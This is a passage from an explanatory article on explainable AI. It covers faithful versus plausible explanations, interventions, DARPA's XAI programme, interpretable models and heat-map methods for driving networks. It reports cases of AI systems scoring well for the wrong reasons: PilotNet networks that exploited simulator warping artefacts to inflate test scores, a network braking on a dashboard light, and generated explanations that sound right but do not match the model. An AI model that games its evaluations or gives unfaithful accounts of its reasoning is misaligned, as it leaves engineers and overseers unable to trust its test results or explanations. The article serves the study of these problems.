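# Explainable AI: designing systems that show the factors behind their outputs

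## What does it mean for an AI system to show the factors behind its output?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to build systems that show the factors behind their outputs. A factor is anything that influences an output and that the system can show to a person, such as a region of a camera image, a named thing like a pedestrian, a style of driving, or a written reason. Most capable AI systems do not show these factors by default. A neural network can score a loan application or steer a car even when its engineers cannot tell which features of the case influenced the output.

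Researchers use the word "explanation" broadly. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it as evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process. An explanation in this sense may not correctly reflect how the system reached its output, and much of the difficulty in the field concerns whether it does.

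### A model that a person can read

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines a model as a fixed function that produces a prediction from an input, given a set of numbers called parameters. This definition covers both Newton's law of gravity and neural networks. Training sets the parameters from past data. Newton's law has one parameter, and anyone who looks at the formula can tell that increasing it makes gravity stronger.

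Suppose a toy driving model brakes the car whenever a score is above zero. A pedestrian ahead adds 2.0 to the score, a wet road adds 0.5, and a green light subtracts 1.0. With all three present, the score is 2.0 + 0.5 − 1.0 = 1.5, and the car brakes. These three contributions explain the output completely and exactly, because the model computed the score from them and nothing else.

A reader can also work out what the car would do in situations that have never come up. Without the pedestrian, the score is −0.5 and the car drives on. On an open wet road, with no pedestrian and no traffic light, the score is 0.5 and the car brakes unnecessarily. A worse fault is that the model has no term for a red light. An engineer can find both faults on paper in about a minute. The explanation describes the model exactly, but that doesn't mean the model drives well.

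If a neural network that works on raw pixels replaces the sum, the input becomes perhaps a few million brightness values instead of three named facts. The network computes the braking score from those values using millions of weights, the parameters that set how strongly each part of the network influences the next. Its great advantage is that it can do the hard part of the job, finding the pedestrian in the image, whereas the toy sum had to be given the fact that a pedestrian was there.

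In a neural network, no single weight stands for "pedestrian", and the same weight may help process pedestrians, kerbs and clouds. The contributions of the inputs also aren't separate. In the sum, a wet road adds 0.5 whatever else is in view, but in a network the effect of changing one pixel depends on the values of the others. The weights therefore hold no fixed list of contributions to read out.

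An engineer with the code can inspect every weight, and the weights fully determine the output. Gambhir and colleagues compare this situation to a pseudo-random number generator, whose next number a person could work out in principle, but not in practice, by following the program.

### Explaining afterwards or building it in

One response is to leave the network alone and explain it from outside. A post hoc explanation is one computed for a finished model that was not designed to give one. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a well-known method that gives each input feature an importance value for one particular prediction. The values add up, so the result looks like the braking sum, rebuilt for a single case. A score for how much a factor contributed is called an attribution, and attributions drawn as colours over an image form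 a heat map.

The alternative is an inherently interpretable model, whose own computation uses factors a person can read. The braking sum and a short decision tree are both examples. Phillips and colleagues call such models "self-interpretable", and others call them "glass-box" models, in contrast to the "black box" of an ordinary deep network.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that post hoc explanations "must be wrong" somewhere, because an explanation that matched the original model completely would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Rudin also makes the more troubling point that an explanation can match a model's outputs and still misidentify the factors behind them. For example, a model might use age and criminal history to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both inputs correlate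 with race in the data, so a second model built on race could mimic most of the predictions. It would yield the explanation that a person will be arrested because they are black, although the original model never used race.

An explanation built into a system also has to be checked. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until somebody verifies it. Their example is attention, a component of language networks that assigns weights to the words of the input. Many researchers took those weights as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on whether they reflected what drove the output. The claim of inherent interpretability is trivially true for the braking sum, but much less obvious for a large network with a few readable parts.

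### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg also distinguished between faithful and plausible explanations, and most later work relies on this distinction. An explanation is faithful if the factors it shows actually drove the output, and plausible if people find it convincing, so it can be either one without the other.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive by copying recordings of a human driver. Its camera image includes the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes, and the network learns to brake when the indicator is on. This works very well on the recordings, since the light and the braking nearly always occur together. The network fails on the road because the light is an effect of braking and comes on only once braking has begun.

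Suppose this car had a screen that outlined the pedestrian and displayed the words "braking for pedestrian". Passengers would believe it, because there is a pedestrian and a sensible driver would brake for one. The explanation is plausible but unfaithful, and a passenger who relied on it would expect the car to stop for the next pedestrian too. The faithful explanation, "braking because the dashboard light is on", sounds absurd but would be far more useful to an engineer.

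The dashboard is an illustration, but the problem occurs in practice. De Haan and colleagues cite driving-simulator results for two networks, one of which was also given the car's past positions. That network predicted held-out recordings better than the other, but had about twice as many collisions when it drove.

People cannot establish that an explanation is faithful by judging that it seems sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness tests should not involve any human judgement of an explanation's quality, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

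### Interventions

An intervention can show whether the car is responding to the pedestrian or the dashboard light. We change one factor, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the output changes. If we switch off the light in the image but leave the pedestrian in place, and the car no longer brakes, the light was causing it to brake. If we erase the pedestrian but leave the light on, and the car still brakes, the caption on the screen was false.

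The idea of an intervention comes from the philosophy of causation. A barometer reading falls before a storm because low air pressure produces both, but moving the needle by hand does not bring rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a "surgical" change, meaning that it can affect the outcome only through the altered variable. If two factors always appear together, recordings alone cannot show which one affects the outcome.

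Interventions also make an explanation refutable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) holds that an account counts as an explanation only if a check could show it to be wrong. On the interventionist view, the claim that the car brakes because of the pedestrian predicts what the car would do if the pedestrian weren't there.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to sort objects in a driving scene. In one example, a car approaches a green light while a pedestrian waits by the crosswalk and another car is parked on the shoulder. The green light is "active" because removing it would change how the approaching car moves. The pedestrian is "dormant" because they make no difference now but would if they stepped into the road. The parked car is a "distractor", visible but irrelevant. These labels describe what matters in the scene,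 not what matters inside a given model, so a network could label every object correctly and still brake in response to the dashboard light.

Interventions require care to carry out and interpret. Removing a vehicle from a photograph can leave the red glare of its taillights on the road, and Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) discarded edited scenes for that reason in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. The result also depends on which output we measure. In the braking example, drying the road lowers the score from 1.5 to 1.0, but the car brakes either way, so the wet road influenced the score but not the decision. Tests of whether heat maps are faithful face versions of both problems.

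### What systems show, and to whom

Heat maps are the oldest display in driving research and the easiest to produce. They show where the important pixels are, but not what the network does with them. In Rudin's example, an image classifier's heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on one photograph of a dog.

A concept carries more meaning. It is an internal variable that a person can name, such as "pedestrian ahead", and the braking sum uses three of them. Someone has to choose the concepts, though, and a network may depend on things that nobody has a word for. Some models instead learn a latent code, a variable that selects among kinds of behaviour that nobody has labelled. One setting might produce cautious driving and another brisk driving, and people name the settings after watching the car drive.

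The newest way to show the factors behind an output is to state them as written reasons. A driving vision-language-action model, or driving VLA, takes in camera images and produces both text and a trajectory, the path of future positions it plans for the car. The text that gives its reasons is called the reasoning trace. Manalu and colleagues identify two claims in the example "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down". The first is that the stated reason contributes to the manoeuvre, and the second is that the pedestrian is a cause of the slowing. Testing the first claim requires editing the text without changing the scene, while testing the second requires removing the pedestrian from the images.

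People want these displays for different purposes. Engineers looking for faults need faithful factors, even when those factors look strange. Crash investigators need them too, because a convincing but false account is worse for them than none. A passenger has a few seconds and mainly wants to know whether to trust the car. People affected by a decision, such as a refused loan, want to know what counted against them, and Phillips and colleagues cite the US Fair Credit Reporting Act and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation as laws behind that demand. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) adds professionals such as the loan officer who has to decide whether to follow or override a recommendation. A survey cited in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) found that organisations often use explanations only internally, for troubleshooting, although passengers and applicants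 feature heavily in arguments for explainable AI.

### Two different trade-offs

People often speak of "the" trade-off in explainable AI, and they may mean either of two things.

One question is whether a system that shows its factors performs worse on a stated measure, such as accuracy or steering error. Lundberg and Lee see a tension between accuracy and interpretability, since the most accurate models for large modern datasets are often ones that even experts struggle to interpret. Gambhir and colleagues describe the loss as one of expressivity, the range of functions a model can represent. For example, a model restricted to simple sums cannot fit patterns that are not simple sums. Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary, particularly for structured data with meaningful features, and notes that a well-known chart of it from DARPA, the US defence research agency, was not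 based on data. The question arises mainly for models with readable factors built in, because a post hoc explanation does not change the model and so does not affect its performance.

An explanation that is easier to read can be less faithful to the model. For example, the braking model can be shortened to "the car brakes for pedestrians". The model has three factors, each present or absent, so there are eight possible situations, and the short rule matches the model in seven of them. It leaves out that the car also brakes on an empty wet road, which is the fault an engineer would most want to know about.

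Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves that any explanation simpler than the model must differ from it on at least one input. Rao treats an explanation as a function that imitates the model, and measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. An explanation that agreed with the model on every input would be the same function, so its shortest program would be as long as the model's. The theorem leaves open how much this matters for a given network, because no general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity, and a network with a billion weights might be computing something fairly simple.

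Rao also shows that an explanation can be much simpler if it has to hold only in one region of the inputs. For example, "the car brakes for pedestrians" is exactly right for the braking model whenever the light is green. Jacovi and Goldberg had already proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, so that an explanation could be good enough for some kinds of input and not for others.

Researchers commonly assume that making an explanation more plausible, or convincing, makes it less faithful. *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (2024) compares explanation methods on language tasks and suggests that designers could achieve both. However, it measures plausibility against explanations written by GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, so it is weak evidence about what human readers would find convincing.

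## What did the main research programmes set out to do?

The term "XAI" dates from about 2016, according to *Interpretable Machine Learning*. DARPA conceived its Explainable AI programme in 2015, briefed bidders in August 2016 and ran the programme from 2017 to 2021. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), the programme manager's slides for the briefing, describes a plan for eight to twelve development teams, each costing $800,000 to $2 million a year. Every team had to pair machine-learning researchers with specialists in human-computer interaction. DARPA then funded eleven such teams, and a twelfth to study the psychology of explanation.

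The intended audience was the end user, someone who relies on a system's output to do a job. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, a 2019 progress report by Gunning and Aha, gives two examples. An intelligence analyst gets recommendations, many of them false alarms, from software that searches large collections of data, and has to decide which to pursue. An operator sends an autonomous vehicle along a route and needs to understand how it makes decisions before relying on it for later missions. Both need to know more than the factors behind one output, so Gunning and Aha define explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale, describe their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future.

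### The notional curve

DARPA assumed a trade-off between performance and explainability. Gunning and Aha write that there "seems to be an inherent tension" between the two, and the programme illustrated it with a graph that later became well known. The graph has performance on the vertical axis and explainability on the horizontal axis, with deep learning at the top left, decision trees at the bottom right and other methods in between.

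The graph has no units on either axis and, as Rudin pointed out, plots no data. DARPA was open about the lack of data. Gunning's 2016 slides label the explainability axis "notional", and Gunning and Aha use the same word for the whole graph.

Rudin adds that a fair version of the graph would be hard to draw. Comparing a 1984 decision-tree algorithm with a 2018 deep network would partly measure 34 years of progress in algorithms. Anyone can also manufacture a trade-off by removing parts of a complex model until it gets worse. And a comparison on a fixed dataset leaves out one benefit of a readable model, that its developers can spot faults in the data and fix them before retraining.

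DARPA aimed to make AI systems more explainable while keeping their performance high, and it did not regard the tension between the two as fixed. Gunning's (2017) programme update, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, showed one curve of performance against explainability for "today" and a better one for "tomorrow". DARPA's programme page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, also describes a more modest aim, which was to give future developers a portfolio of methods so that they could choose their own balance.

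### Three strategies

DARPA sorted the technical work into three strategies. The first, deep explanation, keeps deep networks but modifies them to learn features that people can interpret, or adds a component that generates explanations. A team led by the University of California, Berkeley, applied this approach to several problems, including vehicle control. For that problem, it used the Berkeley DeepDrive dataset and the CARLA driving simulator. Some of its explanations came directly from the model. For others, the team proposed to model what the user already believed and choose the explanation accordingly. For example, a passenger who has clearly seen a pedestrian might find it more useful to hear that the road is wet.

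A component added to generate explanations could learn to write plausible sentences that are unfaithful to the classifier. Gunning's 2017 update illustrates such a component with a bird photograph and a sentence that identifies a downy woodpecker by its black and white colouring and the red spot on its crown. That sentence describes a downy woodpecker well whether or not the classifier used the red spot. Gunning and Aha mention an option that carries the same risk, which is to train a second network to write explanations without identifying the features inside the first.

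DARPA's "interpretable models" strategy replaces the opaque model with a more structured one. The University of Texas at Dallas worked on tractable probabilistic logic models, which include decision trees and can compute probabilities efficiently. Its system recognised human activities in video and text, such as steps in cooking or biology laboratory work. Users could explore the model, correct it and add background knowledge. The team also developed ways to combine these models with neural networks, so how much of a combined model users could interpret would depend on how much of the computation the networks did.

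Model induction infers a simpler, approximate model by experimenting on the original, which stays in place. The system from Charles River Analytics, a research company, starts with user-defined concepts and looks for how a network represents them internally. It then systematically adds and removes the concepts, records how the output changes, and builds a causal model from the results. An interface turns that model into a narrative for the user. The company demonstrated the method on pedestrian detection and the Atari game *Amidar*.

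These experiments are interventions, so they provide much better evidence of faithfulness than a generated sentence does. Their weakness is that they can only test concepts someone has listed. If nobody thinks to define "dashboard light", the method can't show that a car brakes because of it.

### Measuring whether an explanation works

DARPA wanted to judge explanations by their effect on people. Gunning's 2016 slides list five measures:

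- **User satisfaction:** how clear and useful people find the explanation.
- **Mental model:** how well people understand the system, including whether they can predict what it will do.
- **Task performance:** whether the explanation helps people do their own job.
- **Trust:** whether people rely on the system when they should and doubt it when they should.
- **Correctability:** whether people can find and fix the system's errors, which DARPA counted as "extra credit".

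The Naval Research Laboratory, which evaluated the programme, prepared a template for experiments with four conditions. In three, people use the explainable system with full, partial or no explanations. In the fourth, they use a state-of-the-art system that offers no explanations. Comparing full explanations with none shows what the explanations contribute, because the underlying model is the same. Comparing the explainable system without its explanations to the ordinary system shows whether making the model explainable made it perform worse. The teams also had to measure their models' accuracy against non-explainable baselines, so the programme was designed to test the tension between accuracy and explainability, which its graph only illustrated.

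Faithfulness had no category of its own. The 2019 version of the measures includes the accuracy of an explanation, but as rated by users, who generally can't see which factors drove an output. The prediction test comes closer to measuring faithfulness, since a passenger misled by the false caption "braking for pedestrian" could predict the car's behaviour wrongly. But the test reveals this only if it includes a situation with just the pedestrian or just the dashboard light.

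The original plan was to run every system on common problems in the second phase, which would have allowed direct comparisons between strategies. By 2019, Gunning and Aha wrote that the developers and the evaluator would select the problems, and results from different problems are harder to compare. After the first year, they cautiously concluded that all three strategies deserved further work.

The trade-off between performance and explainability remained in official descriptions after the programme ended and its managers published a retrospective in 2021. DOT&E's *XAI* (2022), a project summary on a Pentagon website, presents the goal as a range of options across the "performance-versus-explainability trade space". This wording closely follows DARPA's programme page, so it is not evidence that the experiments confirmed the trade-off.

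### Interpretable models for high-stakes decisions

DARPA treated interpretable models as one option among three. Rudin wants them to be the default for high-stakes decisions, and *Interpretable Machine Learning*, which Rudin wrote with five colleagues, makes this one of its five principles. It defines an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints, chosen for the particular field, that make the model easier for people to understand. In its simplest form, training then looks for the model with the lowest value of

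error + C × interpretability penalty

where C sets how much error the designer would accept for a more readable model. For a decision tree, the penalty can be the number of leaves, the end points where the tree gives its answers. Suppose C is 0.01. A tree with 16 leaves that is wrong 10% of the time scores 0.10 + 0.16 = 0.26. A tree with 9 leaves that is wrong 12% of the time scores 0.12 + 0.09 = 0.21, so training prefers it even though it makes more mistakes.

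This seems to assume the trade-off that Rudin calls a myth. *Interpretable Machine Learning* accepts that very small models nearly always lose some accuracy, but denies that a model has to be very small to be interpretable. It also argues that many datasets allow a large set of different models with almost the same accuracy, known as the Rashomon set. If this set is large and varied enough, it probably contains a model that people can read, though finding it may take a lot of computation and expertise.

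Part of the case concerns the people who enter data into these systems. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, uses more than 130 factors, which staff enter by hand. If each entry has a 1% chance of containing a typing error, the chance of at least one error in a form with 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. A form with five entries would reduce that chance to about 5%, whereas adding a post hoc explanation to the existing tool would not reduce the number of entries.

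A short list of rules would not work for images, so Rudin describes a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training images. It might match the head to a typical clay-colored sparrow's head and the throat to a typical throat, then add up the weighted similarities to choose a species. These comparisons are steps in the computation that produces the answer, unlike the sentence about the woodpecker.

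The ten challenges in *Interpretable Machine Learning* range from finding the best small decision trees to making reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, interpretable. Two of them concern "disentangling" neural networks so that separate parts carry separate meanings, either with concepts that people have labelled or without labels. *Interpretable Machine Learning* considers interpretability unnecessary for low-stakes uses such as advertising, or where a person can easily check the result. In its view, self-driving cars need interpretability however reliable they become, because a fault in the vision system could cause a crash that investigators couldn't explain.

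Rudin also proposes two legal rules. The stronger one would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule has the advantage of producing evidence about the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability even if Rudin is wrong about it.

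### A manifesto of open problems

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), Longo, Brcic and colleagues drew on computer science, philosophy, psychology and other fields to list 27 open problems in nine categories. The version published in the journal *Information Fusion* in 2024 lists 28. The manifesto covers both attribution methods and interpretable models without promoting one technique, and much of it deals with what happens when people receive explanations.

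One of the main demands Longo and colleagues make is that explanations be falsifiable. They argue that nobody can hold an explanation's provider responsible for it without agreed conditions under which it counts as wrong. They give the example of an employer who screens job applicants with a discriminatory model and supplies borderline plausible explanations to avoid detection. They also warn about explanations that persuade people to accept a system's wrong advice, a problem that the programme's satisfaction ratings could easily miss.

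In their manifesto, Longo and colleagues consider a wide audience for explanations and argue that some people need more than an explanation. A rejected applicant may understand exactly how a bank's model reached its decision and still have no way to challenge it. They therefore call for ways to contest decisions and for a justification that the decision was lawful and fair.

They are less definite about whether an explanation has to be true. Some philosophers hold that only true explanations produce understanding, while others think a simplified or partly false one can too. The manifesto doesn't settle the question. On the first view, an unfaithful explanation of a driving model can't give anyone an understanding of the model. On the second, it might, if the falsehoods were harmless simplifications.

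### Building readability in from the start

Large language models made it more urgent to choose between explaining a model and redesigning it. Mechanistic interpretability studies a finished network by trying to reverse-engineer the algorithms it has learned. Longo and colleagues consider this promising, but they cite preliminary results in which greater scale did not make vision models easier to interpret this way. They call for models designed with interpretability in mind and suggest constraining training. One method they cite discourages connections between distant neurons, so that the network tends to divide into modules.

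In 2025 and 2026, researchers applied Rudin's idea of constraining the model when building language models, which are far larger than decision trees. In weight-sparse transformers, training sets most of the connections to zero, and Steerling-8B passes much of its computation through readable concepts.

DARPA's current funding also favours explanations that are part of the system, but supports a different method of producing them. *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (Grosof, 2026) introduced a programme that combines machine learning with automated reasoning, in which software derives conclusions from explicit rules. According to Granted AI (2026), a grants-information company, DARPA published the call for proposals in February 2026 and offered up to $2 million per award over 24 months, provided the software was open source. Granted AI also quotes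 DARPA's definition of assurance, which requires "strong explainability to humans" based on logical proofs and vetted building blocks.

In a car, a neural network might detect a pedestrian and a rule might then trigger the brakes. A proof could show that the decision to brake followed from the detection and the rule, but not that the network had detected a pedestrian rather than a shadow. Detection is the hardest part of the job, and it would still need some other kind of check.

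A second initiative, AI Forge, is a partnership between DARPA and the US National Science Foundation. SamSearch's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Program to Enhance National Security* lists the programme's focus areas as including interpretability, control of AI systems and resistance to attack. It reports that university researchers had until 22 June 2026 to respond to a request for information. Agencies use such requests to gather ideas before deciding what to fund, so they are better evidence of priorities than of methods.

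### Where the agendas disagree

| Agenda | What counts as an explanation | Whom it serves | Expected cost in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA's XAI programme | Whatever helps a user understand, predict and properly trust the system | End users, especially military analysts and operators | A tension exists today, and better methods can reduce it |
| Rudin and colleagues | The model's own computation, in a form people can follow | People who make, check or live with high-stakes decisions | None in general, though very small models lose accuracy |
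| XAI 2.0 manifesto | Several forms, all of them open to being proved wrong | Many groups with different needs | No settled position |
| CLARA | Logical proofs built from vetted parts | Military and other users who need high assurance | The aim is to combine assurance with efficiency and scale |

CLARA returns to logical reasoning, an approach that DARPA's earlier programme had found inadequate. Gunning and Aha recall that early AI systems reasoned in logical steps and could print a trace of them. The trace recorded what the system had done, but it did not give users what they needed, because a summary of a system's inner workings is often a poor explanation. The systems were also too brittle for the real world. Machine learning may make CLARA's systems less brittle, but a long proof can be as hard for users to follow as an old inference trace.

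The same objection applies to Rudin's agenda when models become large. A reader can follow a tree with nine leaves, but a network with thousands of readable concepts may overwhelm them even if it shows its computation accurately in every detail. DARPA's user tests would reveal that problem, but they might not detect an explanation that is appealing but false. Rudin guards against such explanations by insisting that they come from the model's own computation.

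The expected loss in performance also depends on what each agenda measures. DARPA's graph and Rudin's reply are mainly about accuracy, whereas Granted AI describes the choice behind CLARA as between machine learning that is "fast and opaque" and reasoning that is "transparent and slow". Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* lists computational efficiency among the things bidders should demonstrate. For a car, speed is part of performance, since a correct decision to brake is of little use once the car has reached the crosswalk.

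## How can a driving network show which parts of the scene affected its steering?

A heat map over the camera image can show which parts of the scene affected a driving network's steering. Researchers can build a step into the network that gives each part of the image a weight, then display the weights. Alternatively, they can train an ordinary network and calculate a map afterwards. In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, an early example of the built-in method, Kim and Canny (2017) also blacked out parts of the image to check which ones mattered.

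### Attention weights inside the network

Kim and Canny's network takes in video frames 160 pixels wide and 80 pixels high. Five layers of filters turn each frame into a grid of 10 by 20 cells, with 64 numbers, called features, describing each cell. An attention component then gives each of the 200 cells a score, sᵢ, which depends on the cell's features and on a running memory of earlier frames. A function called softmax converts the scores into attention weights:

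αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s₂₀₀)]

Every weight is positive, and the 200 weights add up to 1. If there were only three cells, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The network multiplies each cell's features by the cell's weight and predicts the steering from the results and its memory. Earlier attention models usually averaged the weighted features into one short list. Kim and Canny kept the features of the 200 cells separate, because averaging tends to lose information about where in the image they came from. They report that keeping them separate made the predictions significantly more accurate. During training, the network learns to match a human driver's steering without being given the locations of lane markings or other cars.

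Spreading the 200 weights back over the frame produces the heat map. In the published examples, high weights fall on lane markings, guardrails and vehicles ahead. The map is less precise than it looks. Each cell corresponds to an 8-by-8-pixel patch, but the filter sizes imply that its features can depend on a region of up to 61 by 61 pixels, in an image only 80 pixels high. A bright patch on a lane marking could therefore be caused by something well to one side of it.

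### Removing the parts that made no difference

An attention weight controls how much of a cell's information reaches the later steps of the network, but those steps may not use it. Kim and Canny give the example of trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand. The network has to process them to check that they aren't signs, so a bush can have a high weight without affecting the steering.

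They therefore added a "causal filter", which works as follows:

1. Enlarge the attention map to the size of the frame and blur it.
2. Scatter 500 points over the map at random, placing more of them where the weights are higher. Time serves as a third dimension, so that a group of points can extend over several frames.
3. Group points that lie close together into "blobs" and discard isolated points.
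4. Draw an outline around each blob and set every pixel inside it to zero.
5. Run the network again on the altered image and measure how much worse its prediction becomes.
6. Keep the blob on the map if masking it made a difference, and delete it otherwise.

This kind of intervention could expose the false caption "braking for pedestrian". Kim and Canny classified 62% of the attention blobs in one dataset and 58% in another as spurious. Most of the blobs on the unfiltered map were therefore irrelevant, even though the weights were part of the computation. The filter changes only the display and doesn't affect how the car steers.

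The percentages depend on how large an effect has to be to count, and Kim and Canny give no threshold. Their description of the filter also refers to a drop in accuracy, which is different from a change in the output. If a shadow makes the network steer wrongly, masking the shadow would improve the prediction. A filter that kept only blobs whose masking made predictions worse would therefore delete the cause of the error, which an engineer needs to see. The filter can also miss redundant factors because it masks one blob at a time. If either of two lane lines is enough to steer by, masking one changes little, and the filter could delete both.

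### The effect on steering error

Kim and Canny tested the network on about 16 hours of video from three datasets, two public and one from a Hyundai research centre (HCE) at Berkeley. They compared it to a plain network with the same image filters but neither attention nor memory, and to one with memory but no attention. The table gives the average steering error on test video, in degrees. The ranges for attention cover three settings of a penalty meant to spread the weights more widely.

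| Dataset | Video | Plain network | Memory, no attention | Memory and attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma.ai | About 7 hours, highway and city, day and night | 2.54 | 2.58 | 2.44–2.56 |
| HCE | About 1 hour, highway, day | 1.27 | 1.57 | 1.18–1.25 |
| Udacity | About 8 hours, city, day | 4.12 | 4.15 | 4.15–4.19 |

Attention did not make steering predictions much worse on any dataset. The network with attention did slightly better than the plain network on HCE, slightly worse on Udacity and about the same on Comma.ai. Comparing it with the memory-only network isolates the effect of attention better, and the only clear difference in that comparison was an improvement on HCE.

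These differences are too small to show that attention helps. On Comma.ai, the averages differed by about 0.1 degrees, while individual errors had standard deviations of more than 3 degrees. Enough independent examples could make such a small difference detectable despite that spread, but neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. The comparison also has no repeated training runs to show how much the averages vary by chance. On the training video, the attention networks had higher errors than the plain network in all three datasets.

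Steering error on recorded video also doesn't measure how well a network would drive, because the next frame is the same whatever the network predicts. On the road, a small error moves the car, which changes the next image, and the errors can build up until the car leaves its lane. The results support the narrower conclusion that designers can add this kind of display without losing much accuracy in predicting a human driver's steering.

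### A map calculated after training

NVIDIA used a post hoc method to explain PilotNet, its experimental steering network, which has no attention weights to display. *VisualBackProp* (Bojarski, Firner and colleagues, 2016) introduced a way to calculate a heat map from the responses of the network's filters.

Each filter layer produces a stack of feature maps, which record how strongly each filter responded at each place in the image. VisualBackProp averages each stack into one map per layer. It then enlarges the map from the deepest layer, multiplies it by the map from the layer before, and repeats the process back to the original image. The deeper maps contain less irrelevant detail than the shallow ones but have lower resolution. A pixel in the final map is bright only if the responses around it were strong in every layer.

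The calculation took 2.0 milliseconds per image, fast enough to run in a moving car. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an established method that gave similar-looking maps, took 24.6 milliseconds. Bojarski and colleagues compared the maps mostly by eye and noted that no standard measure of their quality existed.

VisualBackProp uses only PilotNet's five filter layers, not the three later layers that turn their features into a steering command. Two networks with identical filters would therefore get identical maps, even if one steered left and the other right. The map shows where the filters responded strongly, but not whether those responses affected the steering.

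In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network … Steers a Car*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) tested that question on 200 images. They widened the highlighted regions by 30 pixels, shifted only those regions sideways, and measured the change in steering. Then they shifted only the background. Moving the highlighted regions changed the steering almost as much as moving the whole image, whereas moving the background had a much smaller effect. This is good evidence that the highlighted regions affect steering as a group. Unlike Kim and Canny's filter, the test doesn't show whether each region does, so a few irrelevant ones could have gone unnoticed.

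NVIDIA's test cars had a monitor displaying a map of the parts of the scene that affected the network's steering. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that engineers used the map to look for hidden bugs, because a neural network with a fault in its design or training often still appears to work. On a street without lane markings, the map highlighted the lower parts of parked cars, which mark the edge of the road.

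The same report describes a serious fault that engineers first noticed in test results. NVIDIA tested PilotNet in a simulator made from real video. The simulator warped each frame to show the view from the simulated car's position. In mid-2019, simulator scores kept rising while driving on real roads became less stable. Networks trained only to stay in their lane were also making perfect lane changes in the simulator. The engineers worked out that the networks were using distortions from the warping to follow the original human driver's path.

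To confirm this, they recorded one road twice, with a human driving near the left edge of the lane and then near the right. A network that relied on the road itself would drive in the same position in both simulations. They scored each network from 0% (no influence from the distortions) to 100% (an exact copy of the human's position). Networks trained on human paths often scored above 50%, while those trained on hand-labelled lane centres scored below 5% and drove very well on the road. The problem would have been hard to find with a heat map, because some of the distortions were invisible to people and could lie on the same road edges that a good driver would use.

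### Heat maps in recent driving models

Building attention into a model doesn't guarantee a readable map. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) added ordinary visual attention to ChauffeurNet, another driving network, and got maps that were "vague and verbose". Newer driving models often have attention throughout, so they have many more weights to display and more ways to combine them.

Much recent work still relies on visual inspection. *Latent-WAM* (2026) presents attention maps as evidence that a training method focuses its model on lane markings and drivable areas. *TuringPAI* (2026) compares two versions of a driving VLA using Integrated Gradients, a post hoc method that adds up how sensitive the output is to each pixel as the image changes gradually from a blank baseline to the real scene. Its maps attribute the planned trajectory to pixels across seven cameras. One version's map highlights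 a vulnerable road user more clearly than the other's, which *TuringPAI* treats as a qualitative difference that may indicate an additional cue. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models What to See and Where to Look* (2026) replaces visual comparison with attention mass, a number that measures how much attention falls on a camera image while the model produces its trajectory. Attention mass is easier to compare than a picture, but it doesn't show whether the attention affected the trajectory.

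Another approach trains the model to select regions explicitly. In *FocusDrive* (2026), the model names an object, refers to its location in the image, and continues its written reasoning with that region's visual features added. The training examples come from automatic screening followed by human review. The model also learns to predict where human drivers looked. Kim and Canny had wanted to make a comparison with human gaze but lacked the data. Agreement with human gaze makes a display more plausible, but what a human driver looked at is not necessarily what affected the model's trajectory. In later work, Kim and Canny also combined attention with written explanations, and XAITK's *Explainable AI self-driving controller* describes the BDD-X dataset for that work.

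*VLG-Drive* (2026) tests its own attention map by replacing the features in selected grid cells with the average for the same camera and measuring how far the planned positions move. Replacing the 5% of cells with the most attention moved the planned positions by 0.717 metres on average, compared with 0.066 metres for the same number of random cells and less than a millimetre for the 5% with the least attention. The test used only 12 scenes, but the contrast is large. Like NVIDIA's test, it shows that the highlighted cells mattered as a group.

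A much larger test of individual objects gave worse results. In *Attention Is Not Relevance*, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) studied PlanT 2.0, a planner that receives a list of nearby objects instead of pixels. They could therefore delete a car without leaving a black patch or a stray shadow. Across more than 80,000 simulated scenes, they removed each object in turn and compared the resulting change in planned speed and path with the attention the object had received.

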